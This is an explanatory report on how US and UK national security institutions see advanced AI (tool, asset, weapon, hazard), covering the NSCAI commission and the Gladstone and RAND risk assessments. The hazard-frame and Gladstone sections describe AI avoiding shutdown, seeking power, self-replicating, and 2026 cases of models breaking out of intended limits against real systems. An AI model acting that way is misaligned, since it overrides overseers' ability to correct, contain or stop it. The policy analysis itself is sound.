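# How National Security Establishments Understand Advanced AI

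## National security institutions and four ways they see advanced AI

A national security establishment consists of the government bodies that defend a state, collect intelligence about other states and conduct its foreign relations, together with the legislators who oversee that work and the researchers who advise on it. These bodies once treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a specialist matter for laboratories and procurement offices. Several governments now plan for the possibility that AI will match or outdo people at most intellectual work, and their defence, intelligence and foreign-policy officials have to decide whether such AI would be equipment, a source of national power, a weapon, or a danger to whoever builds it. Their answer matters because they control military contracts, export licences, secret intelligence and the use of force.

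### Who makes up the establishment

The United States has the fullest public record, so it serves as the model here. The National Security Council staff in the White House coordinates policy among the departments. The Department of Defense, commonly called the Pentagon, buys and fields military systems; it has styled itself the Department of War since September 2025. The agencies of the intelligence community, including the CIA, the NSA and the DIA, collect and analyse intelligence under the Director of National Intelligence. The State Department negotiates with other governments. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department decides which advanced chips may be exported and develops standards for testing AI. The armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees of Congress write the laws and approve the money. Federally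 funded research centres are private non-profit bodies that work for the government under long-term contract, and the think tank RAND runs several of them.

People move between these institutions and take their views with them. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners, most of them current or former US officials. Of those with government experience, 47 percent had served in the Pentagon, 36 percent in the State Department, 33 percent in the president's executive office and 21 percent in the intelligence community. Including smaller agencies, the shares add up to nearly 200 percent, so these respondents had worked in about two institutions on average.

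This list leaves out the companies that build the technology. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, where states played a much larger role in development. The national security establishment has to learn much of what it knows about advanced AI from the firms that sell it.

### The vocabulary, and a disagreement about AGI

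A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its model weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has, for practical purposes, copied the model and, as the Federation of American Scientists points out in *Converging Risks* (2026), can also modify it or put it to harmful use. Misuse is deliberate harmful use of AI by people, for instance in a cyberattack or in weapons development. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them.

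Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most cognitive work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Governments have not settled on a definition of AGI, and even two UK public bodies define it differently. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the UK government, defines AGI as a potential future system that matches or surpasses humans across "most cognitive tasks". The glossary of *Annex III*, from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, defines it as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across any task". A system that outperforms lawyers, programmers and biologists but cannot learn an unfamiliar job over several months, as a junior clerk does, could be AGI under the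 Institute's definition but not under the regulator's.

An early version of the US defence act for fiscal year 2026 used the "most cognitive tasks" wording, but the act that Congress passed leaves AGI undefined, as Lawfare noted. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), instead sets out three levels that AI might reach by 2030: outperforming humans at a minority of cognitive tasks, matching most humans at most of them, or outperforming experts at virtually all.

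Word choice affects the advice officials receive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2024 wargames, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how soon they expected it. It also notes that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI, however one defines it, which weakens the case for waiting on a definition. For example, a model could help a novice make a pathogen without being good at anything else.

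### Tool, asset, weapon, hazard

Officials think about advanced AI in roughly four frames. Most institutions hold more than one, and officials seldom use these names for them, but each frame has its own assumptions, and policies follow from them.

Officials with the **tool frame** see advanced AI as one more capability to buy, test and field under existing command. They assume that people will stay in charge of it and that its effects will arrive only as fast as organisations can absorb them. The Federation of American Scientists describes a similar outlook among scholars, the "normal technology" view. Its proponents usually compare AI to electricity, which raised productivity only after owners reorganised their factories. Officials with the tool frame worry most about systems that do well in pilots and fail in the field, operators who trust them too much, and rivals who adopt them faster.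 Their remedies are testing, training, cleaner data and quicker procurement. There is good evidence for this view, since current models can solve a hard problem once and then fail at a similar one. But some practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues thought the frame itself was the establishment's most fundamental error. Even an army that chooses not to buy AI has to operate in a world where AI has sped up everyone else's decisions.

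In the **asset frame**, advanced AI is a source of national power, and a country must win and keep a lead in it. The mild version doesn't require a belief in AGI. President Trump's position, as Congressional Digest summarises it, is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards. The strong version is close to the "dominance doctrine" described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). In this version, AI systems become able to do most AI research, so progress no longer depends on the supply of human researchers, and better systems build better systems. The leader's advantage therefore grows, and a small lead at the right moment becomes impossible to close. In both versions the danger is falling behind, and the policies are investment in chips and power stations, export controls, protection for the leading laboratories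 and light regulation.

Critics distrust the people who say there is a race to build AGI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that talk of this race turns private developers into strategic assets, which lets them shape the rules meant to restrain them. That is a fair warning about motives, but it does not settle whether the race is real, since a company can profit from a real danger.

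People who hold the **weapon frame** see advanced AI as a means of attack that could decide a conflict, or that they must keep out of others' hands. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, combines this with the asset frame, presenting AI as both integral to a nation's power and a potential means of mass destruction. Amadori and colleagues list what proponents expect, including new weapons of mass destruction, missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to strike back. Proponents fear a sudden attack by a rival or an improvised one by a terrorist. They borrow secrecy, denial, deterrence and arms control from nuclear policy. The usual objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that this is why AI competition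 as a whole is not an arms race. Denying a rival AI, unlike denying it a warhead, might also deprive its hospitals. The objection is weaker against narrow controls, such as those on a model's ability to design pathogens.

Those who hold the **hazard frame** see advanced AI as a danger to everyone, including its owner, through accident or loss of control. They reason that a system pursuing almost any ambitious goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and that researchers do not yet know how to guarantee that it won't. The idea is no longer unusual inside government. Hansard (2026) records a peer in Parliament citing the head of MI5, the British security service, on autonomous systems that may evade human control. The AI Security Institute found that models' success in its tests of self-replication (copying themselves onto other computers) rose from 5 percent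 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. At that time, it had seen no model try this unprompted. In July and August 2026, however, developers and the Institute disclosed cases in which models working with some autonomy broke out of their intended limits and acted against real systems. The hazard frame supports testing before release, containment, the means to halt a system, and agreements with rivals, because an accident in one country could harm the rest.

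The frames differ on how much change AI will bring and whether its owners will control it. Amadori and colleagues observe that those who believe AI will bring dominance and those who believe it will bring extinction largely agree about the speed of progress but disagree about control. The word "safety" can obscure this disagreement. As the Federation of American Scientists notes, it may refer to accidents, to human attackers or to systems with aims of their own, so two officials can both ask for safety when one wants a test range and the other wants a treaty. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, is a term used by those who see AI as a hazard. The strategy's drafters had clearly heard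 their argument but ranked it below the need for a lead.

### One theft, four readings

Hackers working for a rival state could copy the weights of an American company's best model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to prevent such a theft by a determined state.

An official who thinks of AI as a tool treats the theft as a security breach at a supplier. The official asks whether the company can replace the model and whether any American system in the field runs on it, since the rival can now search it at leisure for inputs that make it fail. Otherwise the loss looks bearable, because the rival still needs chips to run the model, engineers to adapt it and an army willing to change its habits. The official responds with a damage assessment and stricter terms in the next contract.

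Someone who thinks of AI as an asset measures the theft of a model by how many months of lead are lost. The rival has avoided the cost of training the model and, if the model is useful for AI research, can use it to help build the next one. How much this matters depends on how soon the stolen model becomes outdated. The natural response is to put the laboratories under military-grade protection, tighten chip controls so that the rival can run fewer copies, and finish the model's successor sooner, which leaves less time to test it.

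An official who has spent a career on nuclear or biological weapons sees the theft of a model's weights as proliferation. Whoever holds the weights can remove the company's safeguards. The AI Security Institute reports that people do this quickly and cheaply to models whose developers publish them openly, and the original developer cannot monitor how those models are then used. Police might recover stolen uranium, but they cannot recover stolen weights in the same way, because every copy works as well as the original. The remaining options are to threaten retaliation, sabotage the data centres that run the model, or press the thief not to pass it on. Some of these could start a war, though nobody has yet established the model's military value.

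An official worried about loss of control first asks whether the model was safe even in its maker's hands. After the theft, a second operator is running it, perhaps in a hurry and without the maker's monitoring, and no single government can switch off every copy. It might follow that the victim should tell the thief about the model's known faults. A colleague who sees the model as a stolen weapon would object that this helps the thief use it.

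### Why perception matters apart from the facts

The evidence of the theft is the same in every case, but the government's response could range from an audit to an attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of this problem in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He argued that many conflicts come less from the situation itself than from how leaders perceive their surroundings, other states' intentions and the effects of their own actions.

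Jervis contrasted two ways a state can misjudge a rival. In the spiral model, it mistakes a frightened rival for an aggressive one and responds with threats, which frighten the rival further. In the deterrence model, it makes the opposite mistake and conciliates a real aggressor, which concludes that its opponents are weak. The standard examples are the First World War for the spiral and the Second for failed deterrence. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout on the two models, often either threats or concessions will work while the other makes matters worse, so a government that misjudges its rival will choose the harmful policy in good faith.

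American analysts disagree about whether China is pursuing AGI. The American Enterprise Institute's *China's AI Strategy* portrays a leadership that wants to spread AI through the economy, not race to AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* draws on policy documents and industry behaviour to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Part of the dispute is over how to translate one official phrase. *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that the phrase does mean AGI. A post on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, relays the case for translating it as "general-purpose" AI, a much more modest aim. If Beijing mainly wants adoption, an American crash programme meant to win a race to AGI could start one, but if Beijing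 wants AGI, complacency would lose Washington time it could not recover.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply Jervis's argument about misjudging rivals to AI itself. They suggest that leaders who misjudge what AI can do may treat it as a war-winning weapon in one domain and dismiss it in another.

Perception does not explain everything, however. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out what spirals consist of, and points out that some need no mistake. A state may arm knowing that it threatens its neighbour, because it sees no other way to be safe. If the first country to build superintelligence would gain overwhelming power, two well-informed governments might still race, and better intelligence would not stop them.

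### The public record and its limits

Outsiders have to infer what these institutions believe from what they publish, spend and say, and much of the relevant material is classified.

Laws are the firmest evidence because they are binding. The Institute for Law & AI calls the annual National Defense Authorization Act one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy, and the act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to create a committee on advanced AI, including AGI. But a law reflects what enough legislators would vote for, which may differ from what the Pentagon thinks. Some of this evidence may also be secret. According to LegisTrack's summary, an earlier bill for such a committee provided for a public report with a possible classified annex.

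Strategies reveal priorities, but their drafters write them to get a bureaucracy to act or to impress a rival as well as to record a belief. Some official documents do not commit anyone to a policy. For example, GO-Science lists AI systems operating outside human control among risks that could do significant harm even without dramatic advances, under a heading that reads "This is not a statement of policy."

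Budgets are harder to fake because money spent on one purpose can't be spent on another. But the US government keeps the details of its intelligence spending secret, and a large order of computing power could equally reflect hope for better logistics or fear of a rival's superintelligence.

People who testify or answer parliamentary questions do so under their own names, sometimes facing hostile questioning, but they also want something, such as a larger budget, a calmer public or a more cautious adversary. In January 2026, a peer asked how the British government planned to regulate superintelligent AI. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that its definition and whether anyone could achieve it were still matters of debate (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The transcript doesn't show whether she was expressing honest doubt or avoiding a commitment.

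Surveys avoid some of this by promising anonymity. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people through professional networks and further recommendations, and 111 completed the questionnaire. They acknowledge that the method may over-represent people who already think AI is important, and that an entirely US-based sample cannot represent other countries. Their funder, the Future of Life Institute, also runs a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Even a candid survey of officials measures what individuals think, and a department can act for years against the private judgement of most of its staff.

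## The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018 to 2021

In August 2018 Congress set up a temporary commission to advise it on AI and national security. The commission delivered its final report in March 2021, twenty-one months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The report is now useful mainly as a record of what well-informed people close to government expected just before large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, became prominent.

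Section 1051 of the defence act for fiscal year 2019 set the brief for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). According to NSCAI's *Preface*, the brief included competitiveness, research, the workforce, ethics, the risks of military use and "the future evolution of AI". The act defined AI to include any "artificial system designed to think or act like a human", according to a footnote in NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*. The law therefore allowed the commissioners to study AGI at any length.

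Members of Congress, the defence secretary and the commerce secretary chose the fifteen commissioners (The Washington Times, 2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. Other members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Google and Jason Matheny, who later became president of RAND. Horvitz and Moore had spent their careers in AI research, so the commission had members who understood the technology.

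Government departments lent the commission civilian and military staff. The commissioners published an initial report in July 2019 and then two interim reports, and they drafted bills and executive orders that Congress and the president could adopt as written. They held five public sessions and released more than 2,500 pages under the freedom of information law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, had forced some of this openness by suing and winning a ruling that the law covered the commission.

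### What the commissioners took AI to be

The commissioners described AI as a "constellation of technologies" that depended on talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and the work of integrating them. They ranked talent first, because people create and manage the rest, and warned that organisations had usually underestimated integration. They believed the world had entered an "age of deployed AI", in which the main question was what existing methods could do for their users. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) called putting AI to use "a slog even after the science is settled".

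AGI came up near the end of a survey of research directions, after specialised chips and common-sense reasoning. The draft's single paragraph on it describes AGI as "a goal of extending AI beyond narrow, vertical wedges of expertise". This is looser than the definitions now in use because it sets no human standard to match. The commissioners noted a debate about whether a few specific breakthroughs would produce AGI or whether systems would gradually become more general. They wrote that success would have an enormous economic, social and security impact, but that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". They advised the United States not to shy away from pursuing it. In the published version, they also acknowledged that AGI could be dangerous and called for research on value alignment.

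That was very little space in a report that FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* put at more than 700 pages. None of the sixteen chapters listed in NSCAI's *The Final Report* is about AGI. The eight chapters in the second half belong to the asset frame. They all concern a technology competition, mainly with China, and cover talent, research money, patents, chips, export controls and alliances. Most of the first half belongs to the tool frame, since it is about getting AI into the Pentagon and the intelligence community and making it reliable there. The commissioners treated AI as a weapon chiefly in their chapters on emerging threats and on warfare, and they confined the hazard frame largely to accidents with military systems.

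The commissioners used the phrase "loss of control" about weapons. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* proposed research on safeguards against the "proliferation or loss of control of certain AI-enabled autonomous weapon systems", and suggested that the United States might share the results with Russia and China. The precedent was the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation, which Washington had shared with Moscow in the 1970s. The commissioners had in mind a weapon that terrorists steal or reprogram, or one that escalates a conflict by accident, not a general-purpose system that evades its developers.

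The commission had heard a broader version of the worry. In September 2020, three organisations that work on extreme risks and AI safety sent it a submission. GCRI, FLI and CHAI's *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) listed "misalignment between AI objective functions and human goals" among the ways that AI could cause failures in power grids or nuclear command systems. But the commission took the conventional view. A few years earlier JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, had dismissed the idea that AGI was a realistic threat to humanity. In a passage quoted in ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*, JASON wrote that AGI's fame was "disproportionate to its size".

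The commissioners had also seen large language models, which would soon change many people's minds. They cited the 2020 paper on OpenAI's GPT-3 and remarked that few people five years earlier would have predicted text "almost indistinguishable from human prose". In the draft, they listed GPT-3 in a table of current applications, alongside predictive car maintenance and cameras that monitor livestock. Some researchers were already arguing that the same method would keep extending to new tasks with larger models and more computing power. But the commissioners expected more general AI to need significant progress in several areas at once, including common-sense reasoning and new ways of learning.

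The commissioners' expertise did not protect them from a bad forecast, or at least one that many of them soon abandoned. "The AI revolution is not a strategic surprise", they wrote in the draft. They expected to see how research would turn into applications before its full security consequences arrived. By January 2025, the commission's private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), was telling readers of its *AGI Memo* (2025) to expect "the next level of AGI" that year, and Schmidt later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*.

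The published paragraph may also understate what the staff were thinking. In *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024) recalled that many on their team had tracked AGI since the commission's early days. Ylli Bajraktari had been the commission's executive director. The recollection may be self-serving, but if it is accurate, the paragraph reflects what fifteen commissioners could agree on, or what they thought Congress would take seriously, more than a lack of interest.

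### "Not prepared": money, chips and people

The report's main message was that the government itself was unprepared. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, told Congress that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They wrote that the Pentagon and the intelligence community had to be "AI-ready" by 2025, meaning that the foundations for wide use would be in place, such as shared data and computing systems, staff who could work with them, and faster procurement. The term did not refer to any particular level of AI. A four-year programme to build these foundations made sense if the technology was going to improve steadily and AGI was decades away.

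The commissioners wanted $40 billion to expand federal AI research and spread it beyond a few institutions. Schmidt and Work called even that "a modest down payment". The plan included doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion a year. The commissioners wanted perhaps another $35 billion to revive American chip manufacturing, because a single plant 110 miles from China produced the vast majority of the most advanced chips. In all, they expected the federal government to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and they compared the effort to the interstate highways, which Congress funded in 1956 with what would now be $96 billion.

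Schmidt and Work's concern about computing power has aged much better than the paragraph on AGI. They observed that the most advanced research needed rapidly growing amounts of it, and worried that only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to afford the biggest breakthroughs. They based this worry on the cost of research alone, without assuming that AGI was near.

The NSCAI commissioners thought the shortage of people was worse than the shortage of money. The "human deficit", they wrote, was "the single greatest inhibitor to buying, building, and fielding AI-enabled technologies". They had found that the government lagged behind commercial practice in most kinds of AI, including basic office automation. A department that cannot hire engineers has trouble both building AI systems and judging the ones contractors offer.

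The commissioners said the government needed more than a few extra posts for people from Silicon Valley. They proposed a Digital Service Academy, a civilian counterpart to the military academies, whose students would study for free and then owe the government five years of work. They also proposed a civilian reserve corps that would let technologists keep their private jobs and serve at least 38 days a year. Finally, they wanted better science teaching and easier immigration for highly skilled workers.

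### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

The commissioners discussed autonomous weapons, which can attack without human approval of each step, more fully than any other danger. NSCAI judged that such weapons can comply with the laws of war if a human authorises their use and engineers design and test them properly. How often a human has to step in would depend on the setting. A weapon that spends a long time over a changing city might need repeated authorisation, while one operating underwater, where little changes and there are few people, would need it less often. The commissioners were satisfied with the Pentagon's existing procedures and saw little evidence that Russia or China had anything equivalent.

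The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons for three reasons. Governments had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could verify compliance unless foreign inspectors had access, at short notice, to the code inside a country's weapons. And Russia and China would probably make empty promises, so a treaty would mainly restrain countries that keep their word. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasted this position with the view of human rights and arms control advocates, who did not trust that fully autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war.

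The commissioners argued that the United States should publicly declare that only humans can authorise nuclear use, and should press Russia and China to do the same. They conceded that nobody could verify such pledges either, but thought them stabilising, since a country that trusts its rivals to keep humans in charge has less reason to automate its own launch system. This is hard to reconcile with their objection that the weapons ban could not be verified. The difference seems to be how much the United States would have to give up. Its policy already required the president's explicit authorisation for nuclear use, so the pledge would not restrict it further, whereas the ban would deny it weapons it wanted.

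To reduce the risk of accidental war, the commissioners recommended regular talks with Russia and China on how AI affects a crisis. The talks might lead to an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for American and Soviet ships that met at sea. The commissioners also suggested "automated escalation tripwires", limits built into weapons that would stop a conflict from escalating further until a human intervened.

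### The commissioners' interests and the race with China

Executives from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which all sell cloud computing, helped write a report that urged the government to buy much more of it. The commission approved the report unanimously, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). But VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* noted that Moore and Horvitz abstained on two chapters, on the Pentagon's digital foundations and on research investment, because of perceived conflicts of interest.

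The commission defended itself by saying that it had worked in public and consulted widely, and that it needed people who had brought AI into large organisations. This is reasonable, but abstaining from a vote does not undo two years of influence over a text. Even the plan to give university researchers cheaper computing could have sent public money to the cloud companies. The commissioners' interests explain less about how the report treated AGI. Critics now accuse technology executives of exaggerating how close AGI is, but the executives on the commission put their names to a report that barely discussed it.

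A second criticism concerned China. GCRI, FLI and CHAI agreed that the United States should try to keep its lead, but argued that great-power competition "cannot be the sole focus" of its thinking on AI. They warned that rationally pursuing an advantage could lead countries to innovate recklessly, and that rivals find each other's AI harder to assess than conventional forces, which makes them more likely to fear each other. Schmidt and Work nevertheless wrote that America "must win" the AI competition with China.

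The commissioners could cite China's 2017 national plan, which set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and backed it with money and deadlines. They also knew that American and Chinese researchers worked together and that the two countries' companies traded, whereas the Americans and Soviets had run separate programmes in the space race. NSCAI thought cutting the ties that helped American science would be counterproductive.

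The evidence shows that Beijing wanted to lead, but it is weaker support for the idea that a leader would be hard to catch. The commissioners based that idea largely on the economics of internet platforms, in which more users supply more data, which improves the algorithms and attracts more users. This may be true of a shopping site or a social network, but it is less clearly true of a missile defence system or a code-breaking agency.

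### What became of the recommendations

Congress had acted on some of the commission's advice before the final report appeared. The defence act for fiscal year 2021 authorised subsidies for chip factories and created a task force to plan shared computing for AI researchers. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 then provided about $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, slightly more than the commission had asked for. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and the Netherlands and Japan later imposed their own controls. The result was close to the coordinated approach the commission had recommended. The commission's advice was only one reason for the subsidies, since the chip industry had also lobbied for them and a worldwide chip shortage, which reduced the supply of cars, had strengthened the case.

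The nuclear pledge also became policy. In 2022 the Pentagon committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023) called the commitment a valuable first step but pointed out that it could change with circumstances. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia did not join the agreement.

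The proposals for research money and new institutions did less well. Congress never adopted the schedule for doubling research spending, and the shared computing resource that the National Science Foundation opened in 2024 was only a pilot. President Biden did not create the Technology Competitiveness Council, a White House body that the commissioners wanted the vice president to lead. Congress did not found the Digital Service Academy, and bills for the reserve corps stalled. Chip subsidies had industry support and paid for factories that politicians could show voters, while the academy would have taken years to produce graduates. The government thus did most about hardware and least about the shortage of skilled people, which the commissioners had called its greatest obstacle and which still limits its ability to judge advanced AI for itself.

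## Government-commissioned assessments of catastrophic AI risk

A department without AI specialists can pay outsiders to assess AI risk. Two such assessments of catastrophic risk became public in 2024. Gladstone AI, a start-up working for the State Department, concluded that the danger was urgent and that the government should license the most powerful models. A RAND team working for the Department of Homeland Security, however, concluded that there was too little evidence to say how likely an AI catastrophe was.

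### Gladstone's interviews and its argument

TIME reported that the State Department commissioned the Gladstone report in November 2022, under a contract worth $250,000. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* says work began in October, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The office that advertised the contract funds projects to prevent the spread of weapons, which suggests that the department approached AI as a weapons problem. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes the contractor as a four-person firm, founded in 2021 to write such reports and brief officials on AI safety.

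*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) drew on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than two hundred people. They included officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, staff of cloud companies and AI safety organisations, and "formal and informal contacts" at the leading AI laboratories. According to GZERO Media, the interviewers asked people which risks kept them up at night. That is a good way to collect worries, but people who aren't worried have little to contribute.

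The Gladstone team defined AGI as AI that can "outperform humans across all economic and strategically relevant domains", for instance by making long-term plans that would work in the real world. This is stricter than the usual definition. They divided catastrophic risk into two categories, weaponisation and loss of control. Weaponisation covers people using AI to carry out cyberattacks, run disinformation campaigns or design biological weapons. Loss of control, in their account, happens when alignment fails and a future system then becomes so capable that it escapes every human effort to contain it. They cited a 2019 mathematical paper by Turner and colleagues, who argued that for a wide range of goals the best strategy is to gain power and keep options open.

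Harris and colleagues based their strongest warnings on the race among leading laboratories, which openly say that they intend or expect to build AGI by the end of the decade. They argued that competition pushes the laboratories to spend on capability and neglect safety and security. Weak security would let another state steal a model and use it against the United States, while weak safety could leave a laboratory unable to control its own system. Each further group that acquires such a model increases both dangers. Since the harm might be irreversible and ordinary lawmaking is slow, Harris and colleagues argued that the government should leave a wide margin of safety and act before it has proof. They wrote that, in the worst case, the most advanced systems could threaten human extinction, a claim Egan reported for CNN in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must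 intervene*.

Much of this relies on what the AI laboratories say. Of the fourteen references in the report's executive summary, eleven are statements by AI companies and their staff, or press stories about them. Two are Gladstone's earlier work for the same project, and the last is the paper by Turner and colleagues. The references are decent evidence that the people building AI expect AGI soon and fear it, but weaker evidence that those people are right, since a company raising billions of dollars has reasons to describe its product as world-changing.

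The interviews produced some material that no company would have published. *On the Gladstone Report* (Mowshowitz, 2024) discusses a running joke at one laboratory about how much of its work ends up in China, as well as insiders' estimates of a 4 to 20 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2024 alone. Mowshowitz found the low end plausible if a catastrophe meant a thousand deaths or $200 billion in damage, but thought the same numbers would make no sense for human extinction. No such catastrophe occurred in 2024, but that was the likely outcome even at the highest estimate, so it barely tests the estimates.

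### Licences, computing thresholds and model weights

Harris and colleagues proposed that, for the first one to three years, the executive branch impose interim safeguards, tighten export controls on advanced chips and set up an observatory to keep officials informed about the field. Agencies would meanwhile train staff, draw up contingency plans and agree on warning signs of an AI emergency. Congress would then make developers liable under civil and criminal law for harm their systems cause, and create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with the power to license AI development. The final step would be international law, with an agency to verify that countries comply.

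The Gladstone report used computing power to decide which models need a licence. A regulator can estimate how many arithmetic operations it takes to train a model from the chips a developer uses and how long they run. The report based its limits on a "breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best in existence. Nuclear analysts use "breakout" similarly, for the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. The report's example aimed at a timeline of 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, under worst-case assumptions. If contingency planners need more warning than that, the regulator has to set tighter limits.

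Under this scheme, companies would need permission to train and deploy models above a certain threshold. TIME also reported a proposal that authorities "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail for offenders. The ban follows from the assessment's argument about proliferation, but it would also have ended a practice that many researchers and smaller companies rely on.

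Mowshowitz welcomed the plan's detail but thought the thresholds too aggressive. Edouard Harris, the lead author, replied that the report's numbers were all illustrative and that any fixed figure would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz answered that readers would treat the numbers as proposals anyway. Others in the discussion raised the harder problem that better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same computing power, so a fixed threshold allows more capable models each year. A legal limit on computing also gives developers a stronger reason to look for such algorithms. A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold, but the limit would then apply to more and more ordinary businesses.

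### How officials and critics received the report

A notice at the front of the Gladstone report states that the views in it "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State" or of the government. Such disclaimers are routine in contracted research, though the one on the RAND report is milder, stating that its results "do not necessarily reflect" official opinion. News headlines nevertheless presented the Gladstone report as a warning that the State Department had commissioned, and many readers may have taken it for the government's own.

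Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, said that Gladstone AI's briefings had prepared the department's leaders for generative AI well before ChatGPT. His praise, which did not address the evidence in the report, appeared in a Gladstone press release advertising a new series of briefings for Congress. Congress never created the licensing agency.

Outside experts had mixed views of the report. The computer scientist David Bader said in TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) that there was "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats". Mowshowitz agreed with most of the report's assessment but thought it would not convince an informed sceptic, because it mostly restated familiar arguments. His criticism matters more than Bader's because he wanted the report to succeed.

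### Six hazards on one page

The RAND report originated in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed as part of the defence act in December 2022. The act required the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. It defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide (quoted in Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). It also required FEMA to add a strategy for such events to federal emergency plans and to test it in an exercise. AI was one of six hazards to be assessed, so RAND had to examine it with the same questions it asked about other hazards, such as volcanoes.

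The department gave the work to its Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, a federally funded research centre that RAND runs. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, searched research databases for unclassified studies of each hazard and summarised the findings in a common format. They considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in society and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. The last category let them count a disaster that leaves people alive but powerless. The people they thanked for advice included Jason Matheny, the former NSCAI commissioner who by then was running RAND.

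Their ratings, in brief, were:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | Clear evidence of past eruptions, with gaps in the record | Constant |
| Asteroids and comets | One impact with global effects in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation | Constant or falling |
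| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80 percent | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Rising |
| Climate change | Under 1 percent for warming above 4°C | Robust near-term forecasts, doubt about tipping points | Rising |
| Pandemics | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, thin for engineered ones | Rising |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Rising, at an unknown pace |

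The assessment lists the risk from AI as increasing in one table, but states in the accompanying text that the uncertainties are too large to determine any change with confidence. It uses "deeply uncertain" to mean that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, which model of the problem to use, what probabilities to put into it or how to value the outcomes.

RAND chose not to make probabilities the centre of its assessment for two reasons. It expected to have low confidence in any estimate for a new hazard like AI, even one from a careful poll of experts. A single number would also hide the differences between an asteroid, whose orbit astronomers can calculate, and a war, which depends on what leaders decide. The assessment cites surveys in which AI researchers gave a median chance of 2 to 5 percent that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, but treats these as a record of opinion.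 A footnote adds that "Low confidence is not a proxy for low probability," so the assessment should not be read as reassurance.

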